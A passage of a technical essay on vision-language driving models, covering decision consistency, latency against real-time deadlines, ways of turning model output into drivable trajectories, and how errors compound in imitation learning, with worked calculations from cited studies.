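Few studies have directly measured how often a driving VLM changes its decision on identical input. The closest comparison comes from medicine. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 43 home videos repeatedly, using eight combinations of settings and decision rules. Between 16 and 37 percent of the videos received different labels on different runs. In a related test, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied by 7 points over five identical requests, even at a temperature of zero. The paper attributes this to such models still sampling their internal reasoning before they answer. These were yes-or-no judgments, and most of the changes came in close cases. Whether to follow an ambiguous hand signal is also a close yes-or-no judgment,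 but a driving model might be more or less consistent.

*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a trivial change to the input affects a model's answers about driving scenes. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about street images and shuffled the order of the four answers. They define the flip rate as the probability that a random shuffle changes the model's top answer. A small change in probabilities can be enough to cause a flip. With a single alternative to "yield", a shuffle that lowers "yield" from 52 to 48 percent changes the top answer, while a larger drop from 73 to 60 percent does not.

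In the main test, a model got credit only if it chose the right answer in every round. Some drop in accuracy is inevitable with this rule, because a model that guesses will sooner or later guess wrong. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four at random. Its accuracy in one round then tells us how many answers it knows, and from that we can work out how often it should be right four times in a row:

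| Model | Right in one round | Right in every round | Expected if it knows or guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 37.7% |

Guessing explains most of the drop for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Chang and colleagues conclude this in their results, although earlier they attribute the drop to sensitivity to prompt wording. CogVLM did much worse than the calculation predicts, so on many questions it must have chosen the right answer often but not reliably. LLaVA-Video did better than predicted, probably because it kept giving the same wrong answers, which makes a model look more consistent without making it more useful.

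These models are all old, and the questions asked about the content of images rather than what the car should do. In a car, engineers write the prompt and can keep the answers in the same order. Fixing the order would stop the flips without improving the model's knowledge, so on some questions the engineers' arbitrary choice of order would decide the answer every time.

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes-or-no questions that were closer to driving decisions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They used greedy decoding throughout. The models usually answered consistently when the researchers rephrased a question, but the models' accuracy was close to chance when a question contained a negation that should have reversed the answer.

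The models also often failed to adjust their decisions when Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to pictures taken in clear weather. Some strongly favoured one answer. SmolVLM was right 86 percent of the time when the correct answer was "no", but only 44 percent when it was "yes". A model that answered "no" to everything would get a perfect score for consistency, so a test of stability must also include changes that should alter the answer.

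### Repeatable errors and bounded randomness

Repeatability measures whether a system's output matches its output on another run, not whether it suits what is happening on the road. A program that always answers "proceed" is perfectly repeatable, but it will soon crash because it never stops for anything.

Anvar and colleagues' own experiment, in which two language models drove in a highway simulator, shows a milder form of this. Each model received the car's speed and the time to a collision in three lanes, then chose one of five maneuvers. On one highway, Gemma3-12B avoided a collision in 94 of 100 runs, compared with 79 for a conventional network that had learned by trial and error. But Gemma never changed lanes and averaged only about 20.5 meters per second, although the prompt set a target of 30 where safe.

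Anvar and colleagues also examined individual decisions. In one case, the car was one second from a collision in its own lane and four seconds from one in the lane to the right. Under the prompt's rules, the models should have changed lanes, but both slowed down instead. The main problem was therefore a consistent bias toward caution, which greedy decoding wouldn't have removed. The prompt may have contributed to this bias, since it also prioritized safety and allowed slowing down when unsure.

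Making a random system repeatable doesn't make it safer. A model that wrongly chooses "proceed" in 1 percent of its draws would still be wrong about 10,000 times in a million different scenes, even if engineers gave each scene its own recorded seed so that every replay came out the same. Repeatability can even concentrate the harm. If every car in a fleet misreads the same roadworks in the same way, they will all make that mistake until somebody fixes it, whereas with sampling some of them would get it right.

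A random system can also be safe. Suppose a planner approaches some cones 20 meters ahead and picks its speed at random between 8 and 10 meters per second. If the car needs half a second to react and can brake at 5 meters per second squared, its stopping distance at speed *v* is

*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 5)

That is 10.4 meters at the lowest speed and 15 meters at the highest. Two runs will rarely match, but the car can always stop in time. A separate check can apply the same kind of limit to a language model's proposals.

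The limit holds only if its assumptions are true. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2.5 meters per second squared, it needs 25 meters to stop from the highest speed and hits the cones. A repeatable planner that always drove at 10 meters per second would hit them too. The car would need a realistic estimate of the road's grip and of how wrong that estimate might be, so provable bounds depend partly on calibrated uncertainty.

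Engineers can verify a system that behaves differently every time, although Yu and colleagues could argue that nobody can. They can prove that every possible output stays within a limit, as with the cones, or measure how often the system fails over many runs. Verifying such a system is certainly harder, and repeatability makes failure rates much easier to measure.

### What repeatability is good for

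The most obvious benefit of repeatability is easier debugging. If a fault appears on every run with a given input, engineers can see it in one replay and check their repair with another. If it appears at random in 1 percent of runs, they need about 300 replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, because it is noticeably slower than normal mode.

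Regression tests depend on repeatability too. After each change to the software, engineers rerun old tests to find out whether the change broke anything. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call determinism a key assumption of testing in simulators. If 1 to 5 percent of 1,000 tests are flaky, 10 to 50 of them could change their result even when the software change broke nothing, and a real fault could easily go unnoticed among them. Engineers can run each test many times and compare the failure rates, but reliably detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent would take some 2,300 runs of each version.

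After a crash, investigators can learn what the car did from its records, but they also want to know what it would have done in different circumstances. In the Waymo collision, something hid the officer shortly before the impact. With the recorded sensor data, the exact software version and any random seeds, engineers could first check that a replay reproduces the car's decision. They could then edit the recording so that the officer stays visible and run it again. If the software is repeatable, any change in the decision must come from the edit. Otherwise, the change might be due to chance, and the engineers would have to replay both versions many times to find out.

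## Deadlines and the time reasoning takes

When engineers replay a recording, the software can spend any amount of time on each frame. On the road, the officer and the cross traffic keep moving while the software computes, and writing out its reasoning adds to the delay. A decision that was right for the scene the cameras captured can be wrong by the time the car acts on it.

### Why the slowest cycles matter most

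A hard deadline is a time limit after which even a correct output counts as a failure. Whether a planner meets such a deadline every time depends on how long its slowest cycles take. Suppose one planner always takes 90 milliseconds, while another takes 50 milliseconds in 99 cycles out of 100 and 500 milliseconds in the remaining one. The second planner is faster on average, at 54.5 milliseconds, but at ten cycles a second it misses a 100-millisecond deadline about once every ten seconds.

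One late plan won't necessarily cause a crash, because the car can keep following its previous trajectory, which for Alpamayo-R1 extends about six seconds ahead. But that trajectory doesn't account for anything that has happened since it was planned, so how late the next plan can safely be depends on how fast the scene might change.

*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for car computers, measures the time within which 99.9 percent of runs finish. At ten runs a second, that still allows one slower run every 100 seconds on average. For its language-model task, the benchmark uses 90 percent instead, because the task isn't considered safety-critical. At the same rate, that allows one slower run every second on average. The lower standard would be hard to justify for a language model that plans the car's path.

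Driving can also worsen suddenly as the delay grows. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delays to several driving networks. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the networks completed 92 to 100 percent of their routes. At 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8 percent, and collision rates reached 83 to 100 percent. The delay at which driving fails is probably different for other systems, since it should depend on the car's speed and on how far ahead the network plans.

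### Where the time goes

The latency of a VLA that writes out its reasoning is roughly

latency = image encoding + prompt processing + (reasoning tokens × time per token) + trajectory decoding

*Alpamayo-R1* reports how long each step took on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. Encoding the images took 3.4 milliseconds and processing the prompt took 16.5. The model then wrote 40 tokens of reasoning in 70 milliseconds, or 1.75 milliseconds per token. Decoding the trajectory took another 8.8 milliseconds, for a total of 99.

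Prompt processing is fast because the network can work on all the prompt's tokens at once, whereas it generates the reasoning one token at a time. Everything except the reasoning takes about 29 milliseconds in this example and varies little, so the length of the text largely determines the total. If the time per token stays the same, the totals are:

| Reasoning tokens | Latency | Distance traveled at 30 m/s |
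|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 ms | 0.9 m |
| 10 | 46 ms | 1.4 m |
| 40 | 99 ms | 3.0 m |
| 100 | 204 ms | 6.1 m |
| 200 | 379 ms | 11.4 m |

Engineers can cap the number of tokens, but a model that reaches the cap might not have got to the officer yet.

A model that generates almost no output spends most of its time processing the prompt. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) ran a small VLA for drones on an onboard computer. Producing a single action token took 51 milliseconds, 48 of which were spent processing the prompt. Generating three sentences of description as well raised the total to 165 milliseconds.

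Writing the trajectory as tokens is slow for the same reason that writing text is. When Alpamayo-R1 did this, the trajectory took 127 tokens and the total latency rose to 312 milliseconds. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) compared a decoder that wrote tokens with two that didn't. The token decoder took 170 milliseconds for trajectories averaging 17.8 tokens, and longer ones took more time. Of the other two, one refined the whole trajectory in ten steps and always took about 145 milliseconds, and the other produced it in a single pass and took about 74.

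### From delay to distance

A car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) and braking at 5 meters per second squared needs 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 meters to stop. A delay of 99 milliseconds before braking adds 3 meters, or about 3 percent, and 190 milliseconds adds 5.7 meters, or about 6 percent. A 3-second delay adds 90 meters, which doubles the stopping distance. At 10 meters per second, the car can brake to a stop in 10 meters, but it travels 30 meters during a 3-second delay.

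A car can take longer than the system's latency to respond to a hazard. Suppose the system starts each plan only when it has finished the last one, and a child steps into the road just after the cameras capture an image. The child won't appear in the system's input until the next plan begins. With a latency of 190 milliseconds, the car may not respond for 380 milliseconds, in which time it travels 11.4 meters at 30 meters per second.

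*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this effect on a real vehicle. A driving model called DriveVA had to deliver a new plan at least every 1.2 seconds. Its median computing time met that deadline while the vehicle was parked, but on the test loop, going from image to plan took a median of 1.50 seconds, and 20 percent of control steps missed the deadline. This is about what we'd expect if a plan arrived every 1.5 seconds, because the last 0.3 seconds of each interval would be late. The image behind the plan in use was typically 2.26 seconds old, which also fits, because it would be 1.5 seconds old when the plan arrived and 3 seconds old when the next plan replaced it.

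### How fast current systems are

In November 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a VLA with about 2 billion parameters designed to run on the company's DRIVE AGX Thor car computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives the model's latency as 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera pixels to trajectory.

Alpamayo-R1's lower figure of 99 milliseconds, from 2025, isn't comparable because the model ran on a workstation card and was tested with two front cameras. According to *英伟达博客发声*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, Alpamayo 2 Edge processes 22 images from six cameras in each cycle. It also decodes each trajectory in ten steps by default, compared with Alpamayo-R1's five.

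Latency also differs greatly between models on similar hardware. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 took 717 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000, apparently the same kind of card that Alpamayo-R1 used. *FactorDrive* (2026), which adapts the number of reasoning steps to the scene, took a median of 3.42 seconds even on an H100, a data-center chip. The paper attributes some of the variation in latency between scenes to the length of the text.

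| System | Hardware | What the figure covers | Latency | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | Workstation card | Images to trajectory, with 40 reasoning tokens | 99 ms | 3.0 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Car computer | Images to trajectory | 160–190 ms | 4.8–5.7 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Workstation card | Full run, before optimization | 717 ms | 21.5 m |
| DriveVA | Computer in a moving vehicle | Image to plan, median | 1.50 s | 45 m |
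| FactorDrive | Data-center chip | Full run on recorded scenes, median | 3.42 s | 103 m |

Of these figures, only DriveVA's includes a measure of slow cycles. Its 95th percentile was 1.55 to 1.59 seconds, so its delay was long but fairly steady. The Alpamayo figures don't show how often a cycle takes much longer than usual.

General-purpose models are slower still. *DrivingBench* (2026) had several of them drive a real Toyota Corolla, which could keep moving while they worked out the next command. The median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. With Astra, the car typically traveled about 4 meters between the model's last image and its next command, so it must have been going very slowly. With Fable, the car stopped between commands, which made turning harder because the steering took 4.0 seconds to complete most of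 a change from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling.

### Reasoning only when needed

Most driving is routine, so a model could reason only in difficult moments. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s tests, training a small version of the model to reason reduced the error in its predicted path by about 5 percent in ordinary scenes and 12 percent in difficult ones. In routine driving, Alpamayo 2 Edge writes a short marker in place of its reasoning and then decodes a trajectory as usual. Leiphone notes that the published design has no separate risk detector, so the model itself has to detect when a scene calls for reasoning.

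Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDrive*, trained a small planner to decide when to call a language model. During training, they compared the planner's paths with and without the language model, and rewarded the system for calling it only when it helped enough. On short simulated routes, the system called the language model in 28 percent of steps on average. It drove about as well as when it called the model at every step, and used 62 percent less computation. Its inference time was 189 milliseconds, compared with 445 for an older system that ran the same language model at every step, although AdaDrive also handled images more efficiently.

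These methods reduce the average delay but do little to reduce the worst-case delay. AdaDrive called its language model mostly at turns and intersections, where a late answer can be especially dangerous. A system can also fail to recognize when it needs to reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, recommends testing how reliably such systems decide when to reason. If a model mistakes the roadworks for routine driving because the officer is only 17 pixels tall, it won't reason about the officer's signal.

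*SlackDrive* (2026) instead adjusts the amount of computation at each step based on how long recent steps took on the car's chip. This should help it meet deadlines, but could make the car's decisions less repeatable. The car might use less computation on the same image, and make a different decision, just because the chip had been running slowly.

### Letting a small model draft the text

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens. The large model can check all the guesses in one run, since it can process tokens in parallel once it has them. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token.

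With greedy decoding, the large model accepts a guess only if it would have chosen the same token, so the text is the same as it would produce alone, apart from rounding effects. With sampling, it accepts a guess with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the large model's probability for the token and *q* is the draft model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the draft model's probabilities, so the final text follows the large model's.

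If the draft model guesses *k* tokens and each has an independent chance *a* of acceptance, the average number of tokens gained per run of the large model is

(1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *a*)

If a draft model guesses five tokens at a time and each guess has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, the main model yields an average of 3.7 tokens per run, so 40 tokens take about 11 runs. At a 50 percent chance, the average falls to 2.0 tokens, and 40 tokens take about 20 runs. The draft model's running time adds to the total.

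Li and colleagues argue that reasoning about driving suits this method because the next token is usually easy to predict. They also reused computation from earlier video frames and made trajectory decoding more efficient. Together, these changes cut Alpamayo 1.5's latency from 717 to 151 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy. Alpamayo 2 Edge also uses a draft model.

The draft model's guesses are probably worst in unusual scenes, where the reasoning departs from stock phrases. If so, the method saves the least time when a quick answer matters most. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks*, for instance, defines the acceptance rate as the average number of tokens accepted per check, and an average can hide poor results in unusual scenes.

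### Wordless reasoning and smaller models

A model can also reason without writing words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) replaced the text with vectors that represent possible actions and how the scene might develop. Its system was faster than one that reasoned in text, and it drove better than both that system and one that didn't reason. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes OneVL, which learns to reconstruct written explanations during training but doesn't generate them while driving. OneVL processes its hidden reasoning together with the prompt, so it doesn't have to generate that reasoning one token at a time.

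People can't read these vectors, however. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that such reasoning may work well in practice but be hard to certify.

Smaller models generate each token faster but lose some ability. When NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 in different sizes, the 7-billion-parameter version had 11 percent less error in its predicted paths than the 0.5-billion-parameter version. In August 2026, NVIDIA described its larger Alpamayo models as cloud-based teachers for compact models that run in cars. One compact model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, learned from explanations written by the larger Alpamayo 2 Super.

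### Planning ahead

Slow reasoning may still arrive in time if it starts early enough. *AutoMoT* (2026) updates its reasoning infrequently and lets a faster part of the model reuse the result. This reduced the time needed to produce a new action from 117 to 37 milliseconds, although the reasoning behind the action can be more than 37 milliseconds old.

*Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) uses a language model to choose a plan for the next several seconds. For each possible maneuver, such as slowing down or changing lanes, conventional software forecasts what would happen in normal traffic, if a nearby driver did something dangerous, or if a hazard appeared. The language model chooses one forecast and turns it into a plan with an expiry time, a fallback action and conditions for canceling it. For example, the plan might be canceled if the gap to the car ahead drops below 12 meters.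 The system checks these conditions at every step and switches to the fallback if any is met.

Qiu and Schotten measured the "effective lag", which is the time the language model needs minus the time the plan covers. With GPT-5.4 mini, it was 3.07 seconds for plans covering 1 second, about zero for 4 seconds and minus 7.79 seconds for 12 seconds. The model therefore needed about 4 seconds each time, and longer plans reduced the lag only by covering more time. Longer plans also made the car drive more slowly. Its average speed fell from 73.4 km/h with 1-second plans to 68.7 km/h with 4-second plans and 50.0 km/h with 12-second plans.

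The car never crashed in these tests, but each setting had only ten runs of 20 steps, at one step a second. With so few runs, the true collision rate could statistically still be more than one in four. The simulator was also simple and gave the system exact information about other vehicles. Language models that chose each action directly didn't crash either, and Qiu and Schotten don't claim that planning ahead is safer.

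The canceling conditions can use only the gap ahead, the time to a collision, and a score based on those two and the car's lane. None of these values would necessarily change if an officer stopped waving the car through and raised a hand.

### What language models are still too slow for

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey from December 2025, called inference in under 50 milliseconds an unmet requirement for safety-critical use. Alpamayo 2 Edge doesn't meet it either. If it finishes each plan before starting the next, it produces five or six plans a second, about half as many as a conventional planner. A conventional controller can still turn these plans into 100 commands a second.

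But human drivers often need a second or more to brake for something unexpected, so a typical latency of 190 milliseconds no longer rules out a language model, even in an emergency. It is harder to establish how long the model's slowest cycles take. Without a reliable limit on those, designers have good reason to leave emergencies to a faster system, as Waymo does by pairing fast and slow components.

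Models that take several seconds can still help with situations that a car detects well in advance. A car traveling at 10 meters per second takes 15 seconds to reach a lane closure 150 meters ahead, which is enough time even for FactorDrive, which needs 3.4 seconds. But if the car is already entering the intersection at 5 meters per second when the officer raises a hand, a 3-second delay means it travels 15 meters before it begins to brake, far enough to enter the cross traffic. A delay of 190 milliseconds reduces that distance to about 1 meter.

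## From words to motion the car can carry out

"Take the next bend" is a complete instruction for a human driver. A car's controller needs a speed and a steering angle for every moment of the bend, and physics rules out many combinations. A car moving at speed *v* on a path with curvature *κ* (one divided by the radius of the turn) accelerates sideways at *v*²*κ*. The tires can supply at most *μg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient between tires and road and *g* is gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared:

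*v*²*κ* ≤ *μg*

If the bend has a radius of 50 meters and the friction coefficient is 0.7, a plausible value for a good road, the car can take it at up to √(0.7 × 9.81 × 50) ≈ 18.5 meters per second (67 km/h). With a coefficient of 0.2, as on packed snow, the limit is 9.9 meters per second (36 km/h). A car traveling at 15 meters per second would therefore slide off the bend on packed snow, even though that speed is within the limit on a good road.

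Braking uses the same tire grip as turning. At 9 meters per second on the snow, turning takes 1.62 of the available 1.96 meters per second squared. The two forces act at right angles, so that leaves √(1.96² − 1.62²) ≈ 1.1 meters per second squared for braking. The car has to slow down before the bend, so a planner can't choose speed and steering separately.

More precise wording helps only a little. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Waymo's model to write one of 12 descriptions of what the car's speed should do next. One of them, "Brake, then keep low speed," suits the bend in either season, but "low" could mean 18 meters per second or 9. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* lists turning symbolic reasoning into continuous control among the field's core unsolved problems. Engineers have tried three main ways of getting the numbers from a language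 model.

### Coordinates written as text

EMMA writes the numbers as ordinary text. Its prompt contains camera images, a route command such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions, speeds and accelerations. The car's current position is (0, 0). In one published example, the model answers with 25 pairs of numbers, one for each fifth of a second over the next five seconds. The first pair, "0.83, 0.01", puts the car 83 centimeters ahead and 1 centimeter to the side. The last puts it 31.83 meters ahead. The spacing of the points implies that the car speeds up from about 4 to 8.5 meters per second.

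Hwang and colleagues had EMMA write its plans as text so that planning would share a format with its other tasks, such as locating objects, and could draw on what the underlying model had already learned. They accepted that text might take more tokens than a special-purpose format.

The format doesn't ensure that the points are physically consistent. In the example, the seventh point is 6.95 meters ahead, between neighbors at 5.84 and 8.08. If the model got one digit wrong and wrote 7.95, the car would have to slow from 10.6 to 0.7 meters per second within a fifth of a second, a deceleration of about 50 meters per second squared, or five times gravity. Controllers usually smooth the trajectories they receive, which would remove much of a single error like this, but smoothing can't correct a consistent path at the wrong speed.

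Rounding positions to the nearest centimeter can also change the acceleration implied by three neighboring points by up to 0.5 meters per second squared, a quarter of what the grip on the snow allows.

Ordinary language-model training doesn't penalize large numerical errors more than small ones. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token, so predicting a 7 when the correct digit is 6 can produce the same loss as predicting a 1. *MindDriver* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favors those that earn a higher reward. The reward falls as the average distance between the planned and recorded paths grows.

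EMMA can also reduce errors by sampling. Hwang and colleagues drew up to 24 trajectories for a scene and kept the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This discards outliers, such as a plan with a bad digit. The benefit tapered off after about 12 samples. Choosing one trajectory is also safer than averaging them. If half pass some cones on the left and half on the right, their average runs straight through the cones.

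### A vocabulary of movements

The model can instead choose from a fixed set of short movements. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, cut recorded drives into half-second pieces and selected 2,048 that differed from one another by at least about 5 centimeters. Each selected piece became a new token in a VLM's vocabulary, standing for a change in position and heading. The model writes ten tokens for a five-second plan, and software turns them into a path by applying the movements in order from the car's current position.

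This is close to how MotionLM predicts traffic. In slides from a Waymo talk, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Vanhoucke describes such trajectories as "sentences in a new language".

A real vehicle made each of these movements, so each is possible on its own, but a sequence of them may not be. If a token that covers 7.5 meters comes before one that covers 2.5, the car must slow from 15 to 5 meters per second in about half a second, which means braking at twice the acceleration of gravity. A movement made on dry asphalt may also be impossible on snow.

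Errors early in the sequence also affect everything after them. Suppose a plan covers 50 meters and its first token has a heading error of one degree. The remaining 45 meters are then off by one degree too, and the path ends almost 0.8 meters to the side of where it should.

Converting a path into tokens loses little accuracy on average. Zhou and colleagues measured an average error of 6.9 centimeters with a vocabulary of 256 tokens and 1.8 centimeters with 2,048. The larger vocabulary covered 99.4 percent of the movements in their data. The other 0.6 percent might well include hard swerves and other emergency maneuvers, because drivers rarely make them.

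Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on the same driving data to write coordinates as text. It scored 71.3 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark whose score combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The version with motion tokens scored 80.5 and took about half as long to produce a plan.

*AutoVLA-D* (2026), from a different research group, found the opposite. Text coordinates worked better as the final output than every kind of motion token it tested. One possible reason is that the researchers rescaled the coordinates the model had to output, so that the numbers for each time step fell in a similar range. Before rescaling, a point several seconds ahead can vary by tens of meters, while a point half a second ahead varies much less.

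The best version in *AutoVLA-D* first wrote a draft of the path in motion tokens and then wrote the coordinates. Before any reinforcement learning, this raised the NAVSIM score from 88.5 to 90.6. Using coordinates for the draft as well gave only 89.0, so the improvement didn't come just from writing the path twice. How designers scale the numbers and what the model writes before them may matter as much as the choice between text and tokens.

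Finer movements make the path more accurate but lengthen the token sequence. *NativeDrive* (2026) uses four tokens for each second of driving. To save time and limit the buildup of errors, its model predicts all four at once and then moves on to the next second.

### A continuous trajectory

A continuous decoder computes the whole trajectory as numbers, without choosing tokens. Alpamayo-R1's decoder outputs 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second. NVIDIA's researchers first tried using positions, but noise in the recorded positions often interfered with training.

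The decoder uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It starts with 128 random numbers. A network takes these numbers, along with the VLM's internal representation of the images and the written reasoning, and predicts how each number should change. The program applies part of that change and runs the network again. In the version NVIDIA timed, it does this five times.

To train the network, engineers mix the recorded values *a* with random noise *ε*:

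*a*ₜ = *t* *a* + (1 − *t*) *ε*

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded drive), and the network learns to predict the difference *a* − *ε*. If one of the random numbers is −1.0 and the recorded acceleration is 0.6, the correct prediction is 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6. Five steps of 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 then take the number from −1.0 to 0.6.

On the road there is no recorded answer, and several maneuvers may fit the scene. Different random starting numbers can then lead to different trajectories, such as passing the cones on the left or on the right.

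A simple model of a vehicle turns the accelerations and curvatures into a path. For each tenth of a second, it updates the speed *v* and the heading *θ*:

*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + 0.1 *a*ᵢ

*θ*ᵢ₊₁ = *θ*ᵢ + 0.1 *κ*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + 0.005 *κ*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

Suppose the car enters a bend with a 50-meter radius at 10 meters per second while braking at 2 meters per second squared. After one 0.1-second step, it has slowed to 9.8 meters per second, moved 0.99 meters and turned 1.1 degrees.

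A path built this way can't jump sideways, because the car changes direction only by moving along a curve, but its speed can still be too high. The equations don't include friction, so they would allow 15 meters per second around the bend on snow, although turning at that speed takes 4.5 meters per second squared of sideways acceleration and the road's grip allows only 1.96. Software can easily find this error by calculating the sideways acceleration, *v*²*κ*, for each step from numbers it already has and comparing it with an estimate of the road's grip. With EMMA's format, it would first have to estimate the curvature, *κ*, from rounded positions.

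*Alpamayo-R1* compared this decoder with a model of the same size, trained on the same data, that wrote each trajectory as six tokens:

| | Six tokens | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the best of six plans, over six seconds | 0.681 m | 0.644 m |
| Simulated distance between at-fault incidents | 0.59 ± 0.17 km | 1.27 ± 0.34 km |
| Plans with comfortable acceleration | 44.1% | 97.4% |
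| Relative decoding speed | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The error fell by only 5 percent, but the distance between incidents more than doubled. The comparison is less informative about vocabularies like AutoVLA's, because six tokens for six seconds is a very compressed format.

### What reasoning added to the path

The first row of the table comes from an open-loop test, which compares a plan with what the recorded driver did. The second row comes from a closed-loop test in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, where the plans move a simulated car and so change what it sees next.

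*Alpamayo-R1* also used both kinds of test to compare the model with a baseline trained on the same scenes to produce only a trajectory, without written reasoning. The open-loop improvements of 5 percent in ordinary scenes and 12 percent in difficult ones amount to about 4 and 13 centimeters.

The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The baseline left the road in 17 percent of them (± 3 points) and the reasoning model in 11 percent (± 2). Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 percent (± 3) to 3 percent (± 2). The paper reports this as a 25 percent reduction, but the difference is less than one scene and well within the margins of error. The average distance between incidents of either kind rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometers, but the distance between at-fault incidents hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87. So reasoning probably helped the car stay on the road,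 but this test doesn't show that it helped the car avoid other road users.

AlpaSim also leaves out some of what happens on a real road, because the other vehicles and pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. To avoid counting errors caused by poor image reconstruction, NVIDIA excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than 4 meters from the recorded path. This is sensible, but it also removes the cases in which small errors had grown largest.

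### How errors grow

Suppose the car enters a bend slightly too far to the right. The next camera image shows the road from an unusual angle. If the network learned from drivers who stayed in their lane, its training data contains few examples of how to get back. A second error is now more likely than the first was, and it may take the car even further from the situations in that data.

Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), proved how bad this can get. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose that in the situations the expert meets, the system makes a different decision with probability *ε*. A run lasts *T* steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The total expected cost *J* then satisfies

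*J*(system) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

One factor of *T* appears because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because every later step is bad too in the worst case.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced a method called DAgger that avoids this quadratic growth. The system drives, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the decision the system should have made. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the system and repeat. The extra cost then grows roughly as *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost and *ε* is now the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches. In a racing game, a system trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. More recordings of the expert didn't bring the same improvement.

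For example, one minute of driving at ten decisions a second has 600 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the first limit allows the equivalent of 36 completely bad steps. If any mistake adds the equivalent of at most 20 bad steps before the car recovers, the second limit allows 1.2. For a two-minute drive, the limits are 144 and 2.4. Both are worst cases, and an ordinary car that drifts a little and steers back will do much better than the first limit.

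Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has popularized a similar argument about language models. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal error, independently of the others, a text of *n* tokens is free of such errors with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of no errors is 96 percent for the 40 tokens of reasoning in Alpamayo-R1's timing test, but 37 percent for a text of 1,000 tokens.

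In both arguments, a system's output becomes part of its next input. But the tokens in a text aren't independent. Many are nearly certain once the model has begun a phrase, and most of the risk comes from a few, such as "yield" or "proceed". An early mistake also makes later ones more likely. If a model wrongly writes "the officer is waving us through", it will probably continue as if that were true.

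Because of this clustering, the formula overestimates how many texts contain an error. If 100 texts of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total, and the errors are independent, about 63 of the texts will have at least one. If the errors instead come in groups of ten, at most ten texts will have any, but each of those will have at least ten. In a car, clustering could similarly make bad drives less common but more serious.

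Ross and Bagnell's limit doesn't assume independence. It allows for a system that never recovers from a mistake, which is too pessimistic for most driving. If the car is 20 centimeters too far to the right, the next sensor readings will show it, and the next plan can correct it. DAgger works by supplying examples of such corrections.

Language models can correct themselves too. A model might write that the officer is waving the car through, then write that the palm is raised and revise its answer. LeCun's formula would count that text as a failure, even though its conclusion is right. The model is at a disadvantage because it usually gets no new images while it writes, but it can correct a sentence before the car acts on it. The car can correct an error in its motion, such as a small drift, only if it has enough time and grip, and it cannot undo a collision.

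### Why open-loop scores mislead

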